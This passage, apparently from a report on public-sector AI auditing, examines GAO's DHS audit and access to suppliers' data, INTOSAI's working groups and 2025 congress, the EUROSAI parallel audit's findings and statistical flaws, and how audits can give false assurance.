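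GAO made eight recommendations, one on the inventory and one for each of the seven practices that CISA had not fully implemented. DHS agreed to all eight. GAO's status list shows them all as open, but the list is undated and DHS may have acted on some since. The recommendation that CISA document the sources of the data behind the tool will be hard to carry out as written, because the people who developed the tool had left and CISA kept records for only three years. CISA may have to rebuild the tool with new data before it can comply.

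The inventory also remained a problem. In early 2025 DHS's inspector general reported that the department had no formal process to validate the data in its AI reporting, according to Biometric Update. DHS had told GAO that it updated its review process in autumn 2023. Either the changes were insufficient or the inspector general was partly describing the period before them.

### Audits since then, and generative AI

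GAO's main AI audits since the DHS review have looked at policy across many agencies. In December 2024, GAO examined 17 assessments of the risks that AI poses to critical infrastructure, such as power and water. Every assessment identified uses of AI, but none evaluated the level of risk.

In 2025 GAO examined generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. Officials at 10 of the 12 agencies it selected told GAO that existing federal policy, such as rules on data privacy, could make the technology harder to adopt. The White House substantially revised its AI guidance early that year. This is awkward for auditors who take their criteria from executive orders, because a new president can replace the criteria before agencies have met them.

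In March 2026, GAO reported that the AI guidance the White House budget office gives to all agencies had gaps on privacy. The following month, GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) reported that federal agencies had more than doubled their use of AI from 2023 to 2024, and recommended that they collect lessons from past purchases and apply them to new ones. Audits like these can improve the rules for hundreds of systems at once, but they can't establish whether a particular system works.

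GAO does not appear to have revised the framework for generative AI or for agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. Its website still offers the June 2021 edition. GAO's AI topic page says that oversight needs to evolve as generative AI spreads, and points readers to the same four principles. In testimony about the Department of Veterans Affairs, which uses generative AI, GAO again recommended the existing practices. Its August 2026 AI strategy covers its own use of AI, in which GAO (2026) rates itself as still in the early or developing stages.

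The governance practices carry over well enough to large language models, since an agency that uses a chatbot still needs to know what it is for and who is responsible for it. The data practices are harder to apply, because an agency that rents a model from a company usually can't document all of its training data. Testing also changes when a model may answer the same question differently each time. For agents, an auditor would want to know which files and accounts the system can reach and which actions need a person's approval. Practice 3.9, on human supervision, covers approvals in general terms, but an auditor would have to devise the tests. GAO expected some of this. Farahnaaz Khakoo-Mausel, an assistant director on the project, told AFCEA, a US association for defence technology, that versions of the framework for particular uses were probably the next step and might require changes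 to the procedures.

### Suppliers' secrecy and missing records

One objection to these audits is that auditors depend on what others give them. Suppliers may refuse to show their code for fear that competitors will copy it, and they may be unable to share training data such as medical records without violating patients' privacy. Forum participants described both problems to GAO.

GAO says agencies should agree on access terms before they buy an AI system. Contracts should give agencies access to the system's data, model and parameters, and auditors should be able to get test results, change logs and a copy of the model or its code. GAO points to Canada, whose government keeps the right to access and test suppliers' proprietary software when an audit requires it. Such clauses could matter a great deal to GAO itself, because its power to subpoena companies depends on an existing right of access.

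A working copy of the model is the most useful of these materials, because an auditor can give it new cases and count the mistakes even if nobody can explain how it works. Test results cover only what the supplier chose to test. A change log shows who altered the system, when and why, and with saved copies of each version an auditor can reproduce an earlier decision. Code alone doesn't show the rules a model has learned, because those are in its parameters. Reading it also takes a long time, and one forum participant said that such audits could last up to five years.

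GAO's main difficulty at DHS was a lack of adequate evidence from CISA rather than secrecy, and better access to suppliers would not have fixed it. CISA had lost track of the data behind the tool. It gave GAO five test reports, but only two concerned the tool, and one of those tested the analysts' review instead of the detection. CISA also supplied screenshots of faster processing, but GAO could not verify that the faster processing resulted from work on the tool.

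GAO rightly treated the missing records as findings. But like the Norwegian auditors, it relied on documents and interviews and reported no test of its own, so readers don't learn how often the tool misses personal information. CISA already uses made-up data to check that the tool is running. Even without the lost data, GAO might have measured how often the tool misses personal information by putting invented names and addresses into 1,000 sample threat reports and counting how many the tool flagged.

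## INTOSAI's working groups and the European joint audit of 2026

GAO and the European offices wrote their methods mainly for their own use, and no other SAI has to follow them. INTOSAI could spread such methods much further, because nearly every SAI belongs to it.

### How INTOSAI makes standards and guidance

INTOSAI's members meet in a congress every three years, and a smaller Governing Board meets annually. Twelve working groups, each on a subject such as public debt or environmental auditing, prepare guidance and share good practice. They report to a committee that the Indian audit office chairs, according to the Comptroller and Auditor General of India's *International Relations*.

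A national method becomes shared guidance in several steps. A working group agrees on a three-year plan, and one or more SAIs lead each project. In the Working Group on IT Audit (WGITA), the assembly of members makes the final decision on reports and other products. INTOSAI WGEA's *Assembly Meeting Materials* show that the environmental auditing group recently put draft guidance out for comment, revised it and submitted it to its members for approval. The congress then endorses any guidance that will join INTOSAI's official framework of principles, standards and guidance. Handbooks, research papers and training materials can stay outside the framework.

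INTOSAI is a non-governmental organisation and cannot legislate for its members. An SAI may adopt INTOSAI's standards or write its own in line with INTOSAI's principles. If it states in its reports that it follows INTOSAI's standards, it has to meet their requirements. INTOSAI's guidance helps auditors apply the standards but adds no requirements, so official guidance on auditing AI would bind neither auditors nor ministries. It could still help an SAI in a dispute like the one between GAO and the Department of Homeland Security, because an agency would find it harder to dismiss a method that SAIs around the world had endorsed.

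### The Working Group on IT Audit

INTOSAI created its Working Group on IT Audit (WGITA) at its 1989 congress in Berlin, and India has chaired it ever since. The group has 58 members. Its tasks, according to WGITA, include developing standards and guidance on IT audit and helping supreme audit institutions carry out joint audits. The United States presented the group's IT audit handbook in June 2015, according to the agenda of the *24 Meeting of the INTOSAI Working Group on IT Audit*.

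The group held its 34th annual meeting in Hyderabad in September 2025 and adopted a work plan for 2026-28. The plan prioritises cybersecurity audits and remote audits that use the Internet of Things (networked sensors and other devices), according to Outlook Business' *INTOSAI Adopts Cybersecurity, Remote Audits Work Plan for 2026-28*. The article, based on a press release from the Indian audit office, mentions no project on auditing AI. It does report that the Indian office was developing a large language model, trained on past audit reports, for auditors to use. The office announced a nine-month certification programme in AI and machine learning that is open to auditors from other countries. The programme could also help auditors examine an agency's model. The day after the meeting, the group held a summit on AI and emerging technologies.

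In November 2026 the group published the 11th issue of its journal, PursuIT, according to INTOSAI Journal's *INTOSAI Working Group on IT Audit Publishes New PursuIT Journal Issue* (2026). An updated edition of the handbook was also due that year, in four languages. IDI's *Operational Plan 2026* (2025) describes the revision as a "light touch review", which seems too limited to add a method for testing machine learning models.

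IDI planned to start an initiative called Audit Tech and AI in 2026, with a workshop for heads of SAIs, a course syllabus, and a competency framework setting out what technology auditors should know and be able to do. It had meant to write a similar framework in 2025 but postponed it while reorganising its technology programmes. Such training has no official force, but a small SAI with no programmers may need it before it can use a catalogue of tests.

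### Big data, and science and technology

China chairs the working group on big data. GAO has served as vice chair, and Taka Ariga spoke in that role at the group's July 2022 meeting, according to the INTOSAI Working Group on Big Data (2023). The group's projects for 2023-25 included one on AI in the audit process, led by India. In May 2025, 996 people from 27 countries attended the group's webinar on generative AI in auditing, the INTOSAI Working Group on Big Data (2025) reported. Both the project and the webinar mainly concerned auditors' own tools.

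INTOSAI set up its working group on the impact of science and technology on auditing (WGISTA) in 2019. Egypt now chairs it and the head of GAO is vice chair, according to the group. Its topics include AI, blockchain and quantum computing. Papers at its May 2025 meeting in Washington included one on GAO's work on AI and another on coordination with the IT audit group (WGISTA 2025). GAO hosted the group's webinar that December, but the subject was precision agriculture.

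GAO also led the drafting of INTOSAI's last four strategic plans, which put it in a good position to promote its AI framework. But none of the three groups appears to have adopted GAO's key practices as shared guidance.

### The 2025 congress

The use of AI in auditing was one of two main themes when INTOSAI's members met in Sharm El-Sheikh in October 2025. Jessica Du reports in *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Techniques in Auditing* that the Egyptian audit office had surveyed more than 60 SAIs and found that 90 per cent planned to bring AI into their own work. INTOSAI's *Sharm El-Sheikh Declaration* (2025) lists the members' five conclusions on AI. Four are about how auditors should use it, and the fifth, in full, is "The importance of auditing governments' use of AI".

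The congress held a session on that subject. Beckstrom told the delegates that AI is an IT system and that auditors already know how to audit those. He suggested asking why an agency introduced AI, whether its assumptions were reasonable, whether the system is explainable and whether anyone has dealt with bias. He also represented one of the six SAIs behind the audit catalogue, which Du describes as a practical guide for auditors around the world. His point about existing knowledge holds for most of the failures described in the Dutch audit, but not for drift.

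The congress endorsed new guidance on auditing information security. *Key Adoptions, Endorsements, and Appointments Made at INCOSAI XXV* (Du) lists no endorsed guidance on auditing AI, though the list may be incomplete. But the members agreed that INTOSAI's bodies should work together to keep the official framework up to date with AI. INTOSAI (2026) reported that in November 2026 the Governing Board endorsed a revised plan for developing the framework and chose "AI-Enabled Innovation" as part of a subtheme for the 2028 congress.

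INTOSAI does not appear to have adopted guidance specifically on auditing AI or published a draft. The catalogue is the closest thing to a shared method, but only six SAIs wrote it and it is not part of INTOSAI's framework.

### The European parallel audit

In a parallel audit, several SAIs examine the same questions, each in its own country, and compare the results. EUROSAI, INTOSAI's European regional organisation, published one on AI in March 2026. Israel's audit office led the work, which ran from May 2024 to December 2025, and the other participants were the SAIs of Albania, Estonia, France, Italy, Latvia, Lithuania, North Macedonia, Poland, Romania, Slovakia and Switzerland.

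The 12 SAIs chose nine topics by vote: national strategy, budgets, regulation, infrastructure, information security, data, government projects, staff and skills, and language technology. The Israeli team turned these into 92 questions, each to be answered with a yes or no, a number or a description. The team then sorted the descriptions into common categories.

Most results in EUROSAI's *Parallel Audit on AI* (2026) are percentages of the countries that answered. Converted into numbers of countries, some of the main ones are:

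| Question | Countries answering yes |
|---|---|
| Does the government have a defined budget for AI? | 5 of 11 |
| Has it published guidelines on AI? | 5 of 10 |
| Does a dedicated body oversee AI regulation? | All that answered |
| Must developers check public-sector AI for bias before use? | 2 of 9 |
| Are personnel on AI projects subject to mandatory cybersecurity rules and training? | 3 of 10 |
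| Does the government monitor and evaluate its AI projects? | 4 of 9 |
| Has AI made the public sector more productive? | 7 of 9, and partly in another |
| Is there a shortage of AI experts in industry? | 9 of 9 |

Six governments had no separate AI budget. They often spread the money across ministries and wider digital programmes, which makes it hard for a parliament to find out what AI costs or whether spending matches the national strategy. Every country that answered had a body overseeing AI, but half had no published guidelines for it to apply. EUROSAI reasonably concludes that governments have been quicker to assign responsibility than to write practical rules.

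The answers on productivity are harder to accept. If the same nine countries answered both questions, at least three reported full productivity gains without having any mechanism for evaluating their projects, and it isn't clear what they based those answers on.

Estonia's own report gives a reason to be cautious about the combined percentages, which leave out the following findings. The justice and digital affairs ministry had a list of 130 AI systems in the public sector, but experts thought many of them were not AI. The Estonian auditors surveyed public bodies and found about 30 AI systems among those that replied. Most were still in testing and had not brought significant savings, better services or faster decisions. The auditors blamed poor data, staff who did not know what AI could do for them, and difficulty working within data protection rules.

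### Strengths and weaknesses of the design

The parallel audit measured how prepared governments were, and none of its 92 questions required an SAI to test a model. The closest question was how many government AI projects had gone through a formal assessment of ethical risks such as bias, and the published chapters don't give that number. Carolin Prabhu of the Norwegian audit office presented Norway's audit at one of the project's meetings, so the participants knew of a method that examined individual systems more closely. A common questionnaire was probably more realistic for 12 countries at very different stages.

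EUROSAI acknowledges that some participants could not get answers to every question, which matters a good deal with only 12 countries. Four of the nine governments that answered (44 per cent) said they evaluated their AI projects. Depending on the three missing answers, the share among all 12 could be anywhere from 33 to 58 per cent. The missing countries may also differ from the rest, since a government that keeps poor track of its AI is less likely to be able to answer questions about it.

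Some of the figures have smaller problems. The 44 per cent is printed beside a count of six answers, but no whole number of countries out of six gives that share. A chart puts the share of countries with a dedicated AI strategy at 58 per cent, or seven of 12, but the text names only six with an approved strategy. The seventh, Albania, was still drafting one. Neither slip changes a main conclusion, but the percentages are less exact than they look.

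The combined report also doesn't say which countries most of its results refer to, so a member of parliament can't tell from it whether their government is one of the five with an AI budget. The recommendations are general too, often listing what governments "may wish to consider". Unlike in an ordinary audit, no named ministry has to respond, so any follow-up depends on the separate national reports. The combined volume includes reports from six of the countries, and the SAIs of five others had not confirmed that they would publish one.

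But comparing countries can help auditors find causes that an audit of one system would miss. Suppose auditors discover that a benefits agency never tested its model for bias. If they looked only at that agency, they would naturally see this as its mistake and recommend that it run the test. If a comparison shows that only two of nine governments require such tests, part of the cause probably lies with the governments that set the rules, and the auditors could recommend requiring the tests at all agencies.

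A comparison can also show which problems a country is unlikely to solve alone. All nine governments that answered on AI staffing reported a shortage of experts, so a ministry that plans to recruit from a neighbouring country will compete with that country's own ministries. All 11 that answered on cloud and computing services used outside companies, so the access problems GAO and the NAO have with suppliers could arise in any of them.

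Auditors can also compare their own findings with the results. An SAI that finds no central evaluation of AI projects can now tell its parliament that four other European governments say they have one. It would still have to find out which four, and whether their evaluations are good.

### Can an audit give false assurance?

Critics of AI auditing object that "audit" has no settled meaning in this field. One auditor may run thousands of test cases through a model, while another sends a ministry a questionnaire about its plans. If both call the result an audit, a government can use the weaker kind to claim that its AI is safe or fair. EUROSAI itself uses the word both for the whole project and for the "bias audits" that two governments require of developers. The project was independent of the governments but tested no models. A developer's bias audit may test a model thoroughly, but the developer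 has an interest in the result.

A country with an AI budget, published guidelines, an overseer and a system for evaluating projects would do well in the parallel audit, even if its benefits agency were using a model as uneven as the one in the invented fraud case. A minister would then be misleading parliament by saying that the country's AI had passed an international audit, a claim the auditors had not made.

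INTOSAI's standards answer part of this objection. They require auditors to be independent, and a developer checking its own model is not, however good the test. The standards also distinguish performance audits from compliance audits, so readers should be able to tell which kind of question the auditors asked.

But the standards were not written for AI, and they don't specify whether an auditor must run a model, which groups to compare or how many errors are acceptable. A review of documents and a full test of a model can both comply. INTOSAI could not sensibly set one error rate for every programme, for the same reason that GAO left thresholds out of its framework. But INTOSAI could recommend that every report on AI state near the beginning whether the auditors examined government policy, the records of a particular system, or the system itself. Riksrevisjonen's report on central government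 already contains such a statement. Adding one would take an SAI almost no work and would make a minister's misleading claim much easier to challenge.

An audit can give false assurance mainly when its results are good. Six of the nine Dutch algorithms failed to meet basic requirements, which is unlikely to reassure anyone. The published summary mentions no test of how often the three that passed make mistakes, but a reader could easily take the pass to mean that they make few.
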